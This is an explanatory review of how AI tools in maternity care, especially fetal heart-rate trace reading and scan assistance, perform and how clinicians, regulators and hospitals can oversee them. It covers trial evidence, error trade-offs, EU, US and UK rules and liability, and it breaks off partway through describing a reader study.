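# Human Oversight and Safety Nets for AI in Maternity Care

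## What AI does in maternity care and how it can cause harm

Maternity services use software at many points between early pregnancy and birth. Some programs analyse a baby's heart rate or help sonographers measure scans. Others estimate the risk of complications or answer pregnant women's questions. Most provide decision support, which means they give a clinician an assessment, alert or recommendation, and the clinician decides. The software is hardest to oversee during labour, because a baby's condition can change within minutes and staff have only indirect evidence of it.

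### How labour affects the baby, and what the trace records

A baby in the womb gets oxygen through the placenta, and every contraction reduces the supply. *Fetal Cardiac Function in Early Labour and Intrapartum Outcomes* reports that each contraction lowers blood flow to the placenta by 60% and the baby's oxygen pressure by about 25%. Most babies recover before the next one. A baby with little reserve recovers only partly, according to *Placental sufficiency is relational*, so contractions that another baby would tolerate can wear this one down.

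Prolonged or repeated shortage of oxygen leads to acidaemia, too much acid in the baby's blood. Staff check for it at birth by measuring the pH of blood from the umbilical cord, and researchers most often set the threshold at 7.05 or 7.15. *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), a guideline from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), links acidaemia to cerebral palsy and to neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in the newborn that doctors sometimes treat by cooling the baby. Risk factors are of limited use in predicting asphyxia. In one study that ACOG cites, 63% of full-term babies who suffered it had no known risk factor before labour.

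Staff cannot routinely measure the baby's oxygen level during labour, so they monitor the heart rate, which the baby's brain adjusts partly in response to oxygen. Cardiotocography (CTG), called electronic fetal monitoring in American sources, continuously records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. It usually uses an ultrasound sensor and a contraction sensor on the mother's abdomen, but an electrode on the baby's scalp can replace the ultrasound sensor.

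British staff read the trace by the rules in NICE's *Fetal monitoring in labour* (2022), from the body that writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service. They grade four features white, amber or red:

- contractions, normally fewer than five in ten minutes
- the baseline heart rate, normally 110 to 160 beats a minute
- variability, the small oscillations around the baseline, normally 5 to 25 beats
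- decelerations, which are falls of more than 15 beats lasting at least 15 seconds

One amber feature makes the trace "suspicious", while one red feature or two ambers make it "pathological". NICE also warns that the trace is not a standalone diagnostic tool, so staff have to weigh it with the mother's temperature, any bleeding, the progress of labour and many other factors.

### Why readers disagree

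Trained people often interpret the same cardiotocography trace differently, even when they apply the same rules. In *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines*, Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues (2025) gave 100 traces to six midwives at one Italian hospital. The midwives' agreement was 0.35 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fetal heart rate variability, it was 0.20. The three senior midwives agreed with one another less than the three juniors did, perhaps because juniors keep closer to the written criteria.

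Fetal heart rate traces are hard to interpret, partly because people judge small oscillations badly by eye and partly because the middle category includes every trace that is neither normal nor clearly abnormal. The signal is also ambiguous, since variability can be reduced when the baby is asleep or the mother has had an opioid for pain.

Even if clinicians agreed, their readings might still be inaccurate. Ben M’Barek, Ben M’Barek and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, collected 2,950 readings from 120 clinicians, who had to predict whether cord pH would fall below 7.15. Half the babies were affected, so guessing at random would have scored 50%. The clinicians scored 58%. They were right 80% of the time for the sickest babies (pH below 6.98). They did worst in the borderline range of 7.05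 to 7.13, where an early warning would be most useful, and were right only 44% of the time. Years of experience made no significant difference.

### Two harms, and how to count them

A missed case can lead to brain injury or death, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary caesarean. This is major surgery for the mother, and the scar makes her next labour riskier. ACOG attributes more than a quarter of first caesareans in the United States to worrying fetal heart traces.

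In pooled trial results cited by ACOG, continuous CTG halved seizures in newborns compared with listening to the baby's heart at intervals, but it raised caesareans by 63%. It did not measurably reduce deaths or cerebral palsy, though the trials were too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths. Software that flags more traces may therefore cause harm even if it catches more sick babies, so any evaluation has to count both false alarms and missed cases.

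The table applies three measures to 1,000 hypothetical labours in which 100 babies have a cord pH below 7.15. The error rates are those of the majority view of nine obstetricians who read a public set of Czech traces, as reported in *DeepCTG® 1.0* (Ben M’Barek, Jauvion and colleagues, 2023).

| | Affected babies | Unaffected babies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 225 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 55 | 675 | 730 |
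| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected babies the test flags, here 45 of 100, or 45%. Specificity is the share of unaffected babies it does not flag, 675 of 900, or 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, 45 of 270, or 17%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 babies in the 1,000 were affected, the same readers would flag 9 of them along with 245 healthy ones, and fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct. A unit therefore can't work out how many alerts will be false from a supplier's sensitivity and specificity figures alone.

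### The kinds of system, and which are in routine use

Trace analysis is the oldest kind. Computerised CTG began in the 1980s with programs that measured the familiar features by fixed rules, and researchers have since trained models on recorded births. *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, one of the larger efforts, used data from 22,522 deliveries in 14 hospitals, and its model reached an AUC of 0.88. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen affected case above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. General-purpose language models can also read traces. *Smart Pregnancy* (Correia, Mascarenhas and Mascarenhas, 2025), a review of 128 studies, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 77.9 out of 100 on pictures of traces, against 80.4 for senior obstetricians.

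*Managing maternity* (Foo, Choolani and colleagues, 2026) lists AI programs that assist during an ultrasound scan by recognising the standard views, checking that the scan is complete, taking measurements and flagging possible anomalies.

Risk prediction estimates the chance of a later complication such as preterm birth or pre-eclampsia, a disorder marked by high blood pressure. Most of the research is on this use. *Artificial intelligence technologies in pregnancy and childbirth care* (Cho and Ahn, 2026) classified 14 of its 20 studies as risk prediction. Few such models have been tested on patients from outside the data used to build them. *Advancing Obstetric Care Through Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ali, Elhabeeb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 decision-support studies, of which seven included such a test.

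Maternal early warning systems monitor the mother rather than the baby, and raise an alert when her pulse, blood pressure, temperature or other signs suggest that she is deteriorating. Messaging systems and language models answer women's questions, sort their messages or draft clinical notes.

The clearest case of routine use in 2026 is computerised CTG before labour. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Fetal Monitoring* guideline provides for it from 26 weeks of pregnancy and tells staff not to start it once induction of labour has begun. Software for use during labour is also on sale, but ACOG recommends against relying primarily on computerised interpretation, and INFANT, the large British and Irish trial of decision support in labour, found no benefit for babies. Clinicians already use apps that predict preterm birth, but Foo and colleagues call the uptake of AI imaging in women's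 health lacklustre.

It is harder to establish how many units use early warning models or language models every day, because researchers publish far more on building such tools than on using them. Of Cho and Ahn's 20 studies, 14 were retrospective cohort studies and one was a randomised trial. A unit setting up oversight should therefore start by listing the AI tools it has, including functions that came with a monitor or records system.

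### What makes a model opaque

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a model gave a particular output. It can vary widely, even between two models from the same French-led group.

DeepCTG 1.0 is, despite its name, a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. It takes four measurements from 30 minutes of trace: the lowest baseline, the highest baseline, the total area of the accelerations (temporary rises in heart rate) and the total area of the decelerations. It multiplies each measurement (x) by a fixed weight (β), adds the results to a constant and converts the sum (z) into a probability (p) of acidaemia:

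z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Anyone can work out how much each measurement added to z. If the highest baseline accounts for most of a high score, the midwife can check the trace to see whether the heart really is racing.

Because DeepCTG 1.0 is a simple model, a reader can also notice results that look wrong and ask about them. When Ben M'Barek and colleagues tested its measurements one at a time, a larger area of accelerations was associated with a higher risk of acidaemia, although NICE treats accelerations as a generally healthy sign. One possible explanation is that the recordings ran up to birth and picked up the mother's pulse. NICE warns that accelerations on the trace while a woman is pushing most likely come from her own pulse, and DeepCTG 1.0 has no step to remove it.

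The group's later model is a deep network, which passes the heart-rate signal through many layers of learned filters. It has far too many weights to inspect one by one, and no single weight represents anything a midwife would recognise. *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia*, a review of such models, reports that it was trained and tested on 27,662 babies and had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.81 for severe acidaemia. Correia and colleagues put its gain over the logistic regression at about 0.05.

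That is a small gain for losing the explanation, and the simple model, DeepCTG 1.0, was already competitive with obstetricians. At their sensitivity of 45%, it wrongly flagged 12% of unaffected babies, compared with their 25%. In the table, that would cut false alarms from 225 to 108. However, both results come from old recordings, and the simple model's come from the last half hour before birth, which nobody can identify during labour.

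### One labour, from sensor to action

For example, a woman at term might be receiving oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. NICE advises offering her continuous CTG, and her unit might use a trained model to analyse the trace. Six steps lead from her baby's condition to a decision about care, and each can fail.

The sensors come first, and hers are wireless so that she can walk about. NICE's *Rationale and impact* mentions incidents in which wireless monitoring was unavailable because nobody had charged the sensors.

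The monitor turns echoes into a heart-rate signal, but it can pick up the mother's heart instead of the baby's. In a study of the pushing stage cited by ACOG, accelerations coincided with contractions in 12% of recordings from external sensors and 4% from scalp electrodes. ACOG infers that staff may be mistaking the mother's pulse for the baby's in roughly 8% of cases. The signal can also drop out. DeepCTG 1.0 fills gaps of up to ten minutes with a straight line, which could hide a dangerous fall in heart rate, since NICE classes a single three-minute deceleration as red.

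Many researchers train and test their models on a set of Czech fetal heart rate recordings that leaves out babies with known infection or restricted growth. If a woman in labour develops a fever, which can be a sign of infection, a model trained only on those recordings will still score her baby's heart rate, but clinicians will have no basis for trusting the score.

In November 2025, NICE changed its rules so that late decelerations, which lag behind the contraction, always count as red (*Update information*, 2025). A display that still follows the older rules could show some of them as amber.

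A clinician may misread a correct alert or dismiss it after repeated false alarms. Clinicians may also accept a reassuring output despite evidence against it, an error known as automation bias.

The last step is for staff to act on the alert. For a pathological trace, NICE requires an urgent review by an obstetrician and a senior midwife, who must rule out emergencies such as a prolapsed cord, treat likely causes and, if the trace does not improve, consider speeding up the birth. Even a correct alert does not help if both are in theatre with another woman.

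Oversight has to catch an error at any of these links while there is still time to correct it. Machines are suited to some checks, such as comparing the recorded heart rate with the mother's pulse second by second. Other checks need a person, such as the "fresh eyes" review, in which NICE asks a second clinician to review every hourly assessment at the bedside. Hybrid oversight divides the checks between machines and people in this way.

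A safety net limits harm after a model, device or clinician has made an error, and it must not depend on whatever failed. If a monitor has recorded the mother's pulse instead of the baby's heart rate, a second opinion on the same trace repeats the mistake, but a bedside ultrasound scan can check the baby's heart directly. Similarly, wired sensors can replace wireless ones that fail, and a named deputy can answer when the obstetrician cannot.

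### The problem as Foo and colleagues state it

Foo and colleagues argue in their conclusion that AI models are hard for people to monitor in real time because they are opaque and operate at scale. They say designs for maternity care should therefore include hybrid oversight and safety nets, and comply with regulation. Lin Foo and Mahesh Choolani wrote the article, and committee members of FIGO, the international federation of obstetric and gynaecological societies, helped to conceive, review and edit it. The article carries professional weight but presents no new data, and it cites a philosophical paper on explainable AI for the claim about monitoring.

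The claim is still plausible. A CTG signal sampled four times a second, as in the DeepCTG 1.0 data, yields 14,400 heart-rate values an hour from each bed. A model can rescore every bed continuously, while a "fresh eyes" review by a second clinician happens once an hour. Foo and colleagues note that opacity is also a problem, because clinicians may be liable for a recommendation that they can neither interpret nor find evidence to refute. Their partial answer is that clinicians already use treatments they cannot fully explain, such as magnesium sulfate to protect a preterm baby's brain. That defence holds where a treatment has a demonstrated clinical benefit, but most maternity models have not yet been shown to have one.

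The article calls for hybrid oversight and safety nets but does not specify how to divide the checks between software and staff, what the response time should be, or what a unit should do in the minutes after a model fails.

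## Choosing how clinician and model share a decision

A maternity unit that installs a model has to decide whether the clinician or the model assesses a case first, which assessment triggers action, and who checks the result. These choices can change how well the same staff and model perform, because the order of work determines which mistakes anyone has a chance to notice.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The most basic aim is for a person to take over when the model fails. A more demanding aim is for the person to spot and override wrong outputs. The hardest is for the clinician and model together to outperform either one alone, which requires the clinician to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones.

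### Five arrangements

A midwife or doctor can record a judgement before seeing the model's output. The output may then point to something the clinician overlooked, and the clinician has an independent opinion to check it against. This takes as long as an ordinary assessment, plus the time to settle any difference. The method fails when busy staff open the output early or enter a token judgement to get past the screen. Some clinicians will also stick to their first answer when the model's warning is correct.

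Showing the model's output first is faster, because a clinician who agrees can move on. A correct output may prevent a human mistake, but the clinician has to catch the wrong ones, and people are often bad at this. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, cite a study of radiologists reading mammograms with AI support. When the system suggested the wrong category, inexperienced readers were right in fewer than 20% of cases, compared with about 80% otherwise. Even very experienced readers were right in only 45.5% of cases when the system was wrong. Reading fetal heart traces is a different task, but midwives and obstetricians already disagree so much about the traces that they may be just as easy to sway.

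A silent second reader runs in the background and interrupts only when it disagrees with the clinician. It adds almost no time when the two agree, but staff have to enter their own assessment promptly or the software has nothing to compare its own with. It can catch the clinician's errors, except those it also makes. If the software crashes, staff may mistake its silence for agreement.

The 1,000 hypothetical labours in the previous section give a rough idea of what a second reader could add. The obstetricians flagged 45 of the 100 affected babies, along with 225 healthy ones. Suppose DeepCTG 1.0, which flags 45% of affected babies and 12% of unaffected ones, checks every trace that the obstetricians did not flag, and that its errors are independent of theirs:

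extra affected babies flagged = 55 × 0.45 ≈ 25

extra healthy babies flagged = 675 × 0.12 = 81

The software would interrupt 106 times, and 25 of those interruptions would be correct. Detection would rise from 45 babies to 70, and false alarms from 225 to 306. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the obstetricians and the software read the same trace and are likely to miss some of the same babies.

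If the software can also cancel the obstetricians' concerns, it would remove 198 of their 225 false alarms, but it would also cancel their correct flags for 25 of 45 affected babies. A unit should therefore decide separately whether a model may raise a concern and whether it may cancel one.

Sorting saves the most reviewing time. The model ranks the cases, and staff start with those at the top or look only at those above a threshold. They can catch false alarms among the cases they review, but if the model ranks an affected baby low, staff review that case later or not at all. To find out how often this happens, someone has to review a random sample of low-ranked cases.

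In the last option, the software completes a step by itself while a person supervises. This takes little staff time per case, but the supervisor has to notice an error before it does harm, and attention tends to slip when the software is usually right. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call this "human-on-the-loop" and reserve it for low-risk work. They want clinical decision support to be "human-in-the-loop", with a person reviewing or correcting outputs as they appear, though they accept that review can delay urgent decisions. Matching oversight to risk alone is therefore not enough in maternity care, where the riskiest decisions are often those that leave the least time for review.

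### Applying the choice to three tasks

The choice depends partly on how long staff have before harm occurs, whether they can undo the action, what the clinician knows that is missing from the model's input, and whether a reviewer is available.

| | Trace in late labour | 20-week scan | First-trimester pre-eclampsia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Minutes | Usually weeks or months | Weeks or months |
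| Can staff undo the action? | Not a caesarean | They can recheck a referral | They can stop aspirin |
| What the clinician may know | Fever, bleeding, drugs, progress of labour | Baby's position, poor views, family history | Wrongly entered data, illnesses the score omits |
| Who is free to review? | Often nobody | A specialist, from stored images | A midwife or doctor, within days |
| Suitable arrangement | Clinician first, with a second reader between assessments | Supervised automation of routine steps, then a second reader | Model first, sorting women for treatment |

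In late labour, the hourly assessment that NICE requires is a natural point for the midwife to grade the trace before seeing the software's grade. A baby can deteriorate well before the next assessment, so the software should be able to interrupt her between assessments. It should not be able to override her concern, because she may know that the mother has a fever or is bleeding. If no one is free to respond to its alerts, the unit needs other reviewers, such as a remote monitoring hub, before it can count the software as a safety net.

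A pre-eclampsia score combines a woman's history with measurements such as blood pressure. Few clinicians could do that calculation in their heads, so there is little point in asking a midwife to guess the risk first. Her time is better spent checking the inputs, since a wrong due date or weight can distort the result. The usual preventive treatment, low-dose aspirin, is cheap and easy to stop, but it works best if women start it by about 16 weeks. A falsely low score that nobody reviews is therefore more dangerous than a falsely high one. Clinicians should be able to offer treatment to a woman with a condition such as kidney disease, whatever her score.

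At the 20-week scan, the sonographer has to find standard views, save images, take measurements and decide whether anything looks abnormal. Software can take over some of these tasks without suggesting a diagnosis, and researchers have tested this in a randomised trial.

### The trial of AI-assisted fetal heart scanning

Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, recruited 58 sonographers and 78 pregnant women, 26 of whom were carrying a baby with congenital heart disease. On each study day, the researchers usually invited three women and two sonographers. They randomly assigned one sonographer to scan with the AI tool and the other to scan in the standard way, and each woman had both scans. The sonographers did not know which babies had heart disease, or that heart disease was the subject of the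 trial.

The tool recognised and saved 13 standard views and took four measurements while the sonographer moved the probe. Afterwards, the sonographer could accept the image the tool proposed for each view or pick from eight others. The sonographer alone decided whether the heart was normal.

| | With AI | Standard scan |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with heart disease detected | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
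| Healthy hearts correctly cleared | 52 of 52 (100%) | 48 of 52 (92.3%) |
| Median scan time | 11.4 minutes | 19.7 minutes |
| Median scan and report time | 15.6 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Median workload score | 35.2 | 46.5 |

The time saving was large and unlikely to be due to chance. The sonographers also reported less mental effort on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt.

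The accuracy results are much less certain. One extra baby accounts for the whole difference in detection. Day and colleagues designed the trial to be large enough to rule out a 25-percentage-point fall in sensitivity, so it could easily have missed a smaller fall that would matter in a national screening programme. In *AI speeds up fetal ultrasound scan times*, Allegretto reported higher diagnostic performance with AI, with a sensitivity of 88.9% compared with 81.5% without it. Those figures cover all malformations, and the difference between them was not statistically significant either.

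The trial also shows how supervision can fail. Experts who did not know how each image had been obtained rated fewer of the AI-saved images as clinically acceptable than of those saved without AI. For the coronal view of the spine, 15% were acceptable with AI and 55% without. The scans often contained better images. When the researchers later used a second model to shortlist images from the same scans, and an experienced sonographer chose among them, 57% of the coronal spine images were acceptable. The original sonographers could review only the images that the software offered them.

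Four suspected abnormalities outside the heart, including a cleft lip, turned out not to exist, and all four came from AI-assisted scans. Three of these babies did have heart disease, so their scans were not counted as false positives. Four cases are too few to show that the tool caused the mistakes, but a larger trial should count such mistakes.

Conditions also differed from routine screening. A third of the babies had heart disease, far more than a sonographer would normally see, and the pregnancies averaged about 25 weeks. The sonographers had 15 minutes of training and used the tool for a single session, too short to show whether they would become less careful over time.

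A much larger trial, FRAIYA, began recruiting in April 2026. It aims to enrol 9,566 women having routine NHS scans and to finish in June 2027, according to its entry in the public ISRCTN trial register, *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026). Women in the AI group have an assisted scan followed by an AI-assisted second review. The main outcomes are scan time and the share of anomalies detected. Because every woman in that group gets both tools, a better detection rate would not by itself show which tool had helped.

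### Designing the split with staff: Fit4Labour

Day and colleagues built their tool and then tested it with sonographers who had never seen it. The University of Oxford team behind Fit4Labour, a research tool for assessing women at the start of labour, involved midwives and doctors while still changing the design. Fit4Labour combines computerised CTG with risk factors such as the mother's age and diabetes. After 20 and 60 minutes of recording, it reports a green, amber or red category and a numerical risk of severe harm to the baby.

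*Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool* (Tome, Laurent and colleagues) describes work with 26 staff at three NHS hospitals between December 2022 and May 2025. Seven midwives and five doctors in Oxford tried successive versions of the tool, and the team revised it after each round. The team then froze the design and tested it in Birmingham and Buckinghamshire. Staff there gave it an average of 85.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where anything above 80 counts as excellent. Birmingham's midwives gave it a lower score of 76.3.

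The interviews were more useful than the scores for deciding how to share the work. Staff wanted a "co-pilot" that left the decision with them. Junior midwives said a written risk score would make them more confident when calling a senior colleague, which suggests that the tool could help with escalation even when the midwife learns nothing new from it. Staff also noticed that the tool omitted reduced fetal movements, previous stillbirth, bleeding before labour and babies who were small for their age. A doctor warned that the output could look very precise while missing an important risk. The clinician has information here that the model lacks, so a unit could require staff to check for the missing factors before they accept a green result.

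Some staff feared colleagues would lose skills or take shortcuts. Others said a 60-minute report would come too late in a busy triage area, or pointed to poor Wi-Fi and missing chargers.

Every session was a simulation. Tome and colleagues measured how easily staff could operate the tool, not whether they would notice a wrong score. The design gives the midwife and the doctor the same risk score, which helps them communicate. But a doctor who sees the score before the trace can no longer check the score independently.

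### What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 covers the system's design, which must allow people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Its fourth paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces in part, adds that the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

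Article 26 applies to deployers, which include hospitals. Santangelo and colleagues list its main duties, which are to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The article also requires those staff to have the necessary training, authority and support. A hospital that gives a midwife an override button but no time to look at the trace would arguably not meet that standard.

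Most diagnostic software falls into the high-risk group, because it is a medical device that needs an outside body to assess it. However, neither article applies to such devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules and set these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage
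- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices
- 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities

Until August 2028, AI medical devices have to meet only the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. Systems already on the market when the EU AI Act's rules begin to apply are exempt from them unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore install a trace-reading model in 2027 and keep using it for years without coming under Article 26 of the Act.

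The same regulation also weakened a duty already in force. Suppliers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The rules may change further. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a proposal that would keep AI medical devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, though the European Commission could restore some of them later. The CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposes this because it would end the guarantee of human oversight. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate the device rules. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation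 and human oversight for high-risk devices. The committee's position has not changed the law. A hospital planning for 2028 would be sensible to prepare for Article 26 anyway, since most of what it requires is good practice.

### The American and British positions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical devices and does not tell clinicians how to practise. The main question is therefore whether a piece of decision support counts as a device. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

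- it does not analyse a medical image or a pattern in a signal
- it works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline
- it supports a health professional's decision
- it lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software

Programs that read fetal heart traces or ultrasound images fail the first condition, however well they explain their outputs.

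The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To review the basis of a recommendation, a clinician needs to know which inputs the software used, how it reached the result and what evidence supports it. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time for this when a decision is time-critical. Software that warns of sudden deterioration in a mother would therefore remain a device even if it used only her recorded pulse and temperature. This position is more realistic than assuming that an on-screen explanation is enough for human review.

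The revision relaxed the guidance on software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software would otherwise be exempt.

Britain has no equivalent of Articles 14 and 26. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

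When English hospitals deploy software, an NHS safety standard called DCB0160 already requires them to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify hazards and record how they will control them. A unit could use this process to document how it has chosen to divide decisions between clinician and model. For example, it could list "the midwife accepts a false green result" as a hazard, and asking her to grade the trace before she sees the result as a control.

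### Who is liable when the model is wrong

Liability matters a great deal in maternity care because injuries can last a lifetime. Santangelo and colleagues report that obstetrics accounted for 11% of clinical negligence claims in England in 2025/26 but 55% of their value.

A clinician who uses a model still owes the patient a duty of care. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way, and whether that body's reasoning was logical. A midwife who accepts a green result while the mother is bleeding heavily is unlikely to have a good defence. She probably has one if she overrules a red alert after finding that the sensor has picked up the mother's pulse, checks the baby's heart another way and records her reasons. The NHS trust normally pays compensation for its employees' negligence, but a clinician can still face professional discipline.

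According to Santangelo and colleagues, responsibility may fall mainly on the clinician who follows an obviously implausible output, the supplier whose system fails despite proper use, or the hospital that installed the system without adequate testing, training or staffing. Real cases can involve all three. The review found little published evidence of litigation over AI in the specialty, so this division rests on legal reasoning rather than decided cases.

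The professional standard can also change. If guidelines came to recommend a well-tested model, ignoring it without good reason could count as negligence. Trace-reading software in labour has not reached that point, since ACOG advises against relying on it.

Even so, clinicians may feel safer following an alert than overruling it. If the baby is later injured, an ignored red alert leaves a damaging entry in the log, while an unnecessary caesarean is less likely to lead to a large claim. Some staff who tested Fit4Labour raised medico-legal worries. A unit can reduce this pressure by making it quick to record a reason for overruling the software, and by reviewing unnecessary interventions as seriously as missed cases.

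Suppliers in the EU will soon find it harder to avoid responsibility. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume that a product was defective or caused the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Whether a clinician or hospital was at fault will still depend on national law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025.

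### Does the power to override add any safety?

Critics argue that a right to overrule a model can make things worse, because the hospital and the supplier can blame the clinician for errors the clinician had no realistic chance of catching. Kandikatla and Radeljić call a person who absorbs this blame a "moral crumple zone". They also cite the view that people cannot perform the oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

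The mammography results support the critics. Those radiologists were free to reject the suggestion, but most of the inexperienced ones still reached the wrong answer. Frequent overriding would not prove that oversight works either, because overriding adds safety only if clinicians can tell wrong alerts from right ones. In the hypothetical 1,000 labours, 45 of the 270 alerts were for affected babies. If clinicians dismissed half of the alerts at random, they would avoid about 112 false alarms but also miss about 22 babies who needed help.

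Clinicians can sometimes oversee a model effectively because they have information it lacks. A midwife can feel the mother's pulse or see that a sensor has slipped. Santangelo and colleagues say that control is meaningful only if the person has enough competence, time, information and authority, and an effective alternative to following the output. A sonographer who can repeat a view or ask a specialist to look at the stored images may have all of these. A midwife caring for two women in late labour may have the competence and authority but not the time. In her case, critics of human oversight are largely right, and the remedy is to add staff or make the arrangement less demanding rather than to state her responsibility more clearly.

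A unit can test whether staff catch a model's errors before the model goes live. It can give staff simulated cases in which some outputs are wrong, keep their usual workload and time limits, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. If staff catch few of the errors, the unit should not list human override as a safeguard for that task.

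## Trials of decision support in labour

Simulated cases can test whether staff catch a model's errors, but not whether using the model improves outcomes for mothers and babies. To test that, researchers have to compare clinicians who have the model with clinicians who do not, on similar patients. A supplier's report that its model outperforms obstetricians does not establish that outcomes will improve, because on a labour ward the obstetrician still decides and may ignore the model when it is right.

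Software that reads fetal heart rate traces helps a baby only if it detects a real problem, the clinician believes the warning and someone acts on it in time. Most studies test only whether the software detects the problem.

| Kind of study | What researchers compare | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | The software's reading and the experts' reading | Whether the experts are right, and whether staff read better with the software |
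| Reader study | Clinicians' readings of old recordings, with and without the software | What the same clinicians would do in a real labour |
| Before-and-after study | A unit's results before and after it installs the software | Whether the software or some other change made the difference |
| Randomised trial with clinical outcomes | Births with and without the software, allocated by chance | Effects on very rare outcomes, and the effects of other products |

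A randomised trial assigns women by chance to care with or without the software, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. This makes it the strongest of the four designs, but it is also slow and expensive, and researchers seem to have completed only two large trials of software that reads the heart-rate trace in labour.

### Agreement with expert nurses

A recent example of the first kind is *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026). GE HealthCare is developing the algorithm and employs most of the researchers. The algorithm labelled 800 half-hour traces from five American hospitals, and ten experienced labour nurses labelled 80 each. Panels of three specially certified nurses then compared the two sets of labels, without knowing which came from the software, and accepted one, both or neither.

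| Feature | Nurse's label accepted | Algorithm's label accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline heart rate | 69% | 66% |
| Variability | 91% | 93% |
| Accelerations | 93% | 90% |
| Decelerations | 81% | 73% |
| Type of deceleration | 74% | 65% |
| Contraction frequency | 43% | 35% |
| Contraction duration | 44% | 22% |

A new method is non-inferior if it is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Here the margin was 15 percentage points, and the algorithm was non-inferior on every measure except contraction duration. When the researchers reanalysed the data with a 20-second tolerance, the gap for duration shrank to about 14 points, but its uncertainty range still extended beyond 15.

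For decelerations, the algorithm passed as "non-inferior" even though it was almost certainly worse than the nurses, whose advantage was probably between 3.7 and 10.6 points. A buyer could easily read "non-inferior" as "just as good". The algorithm found decelerations in 74% of the traces that the panel judged to have them, compared with 91% for the nurses. That is a poor result for software that might serve as a second reader.

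The panel is also a questionable standard. It accepted fewer than half of the nurses' labels for contractions and rejected both duration labels in 330 of the 800 traces. The algorithm had learned from nurses' labels, so even perfect agreement could mean that it had reproduced their mistakes.

Pardasani and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may reduce variation between readers and make clinicians more confident. They did not test either effect, because no nurse saw the algorithm's output before labelling a trace. They also did not compare the labels with the babies' condition at birth. Pardasani, Becker and colleagues called the algorithm a prototype in their February 2026 conference abstract, *Non‐Inferiority Analysis of an FHR AI Algorithm to Clinician Interpretation*, and the evidence so far fits that description.

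### The DeepCTG reader study

A reader study comes closer to showing whether the software helps clinicians, because they use it in the study. *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (Ben M’Barek, Ben M’Barek and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent one. It tested DeepCTG 1.0, the simple four-measurement model described earlier, with 211 midwives, obstetricians and trainees from 23 countries. Participants reviewed up to 100 old traces each on a website and predicted whether each baby's cord pH had been below 7.15, making 8,219 assessments in total.

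The website showed each participant the model's analysis in a randomly chosen two-thirds of cases. The analysis marked the baseline, accelerations and decelerations on the trace, gave a probability of acidaemia and showed how much each measurement had contributed to it. After every case, participants learned whether they had been right.

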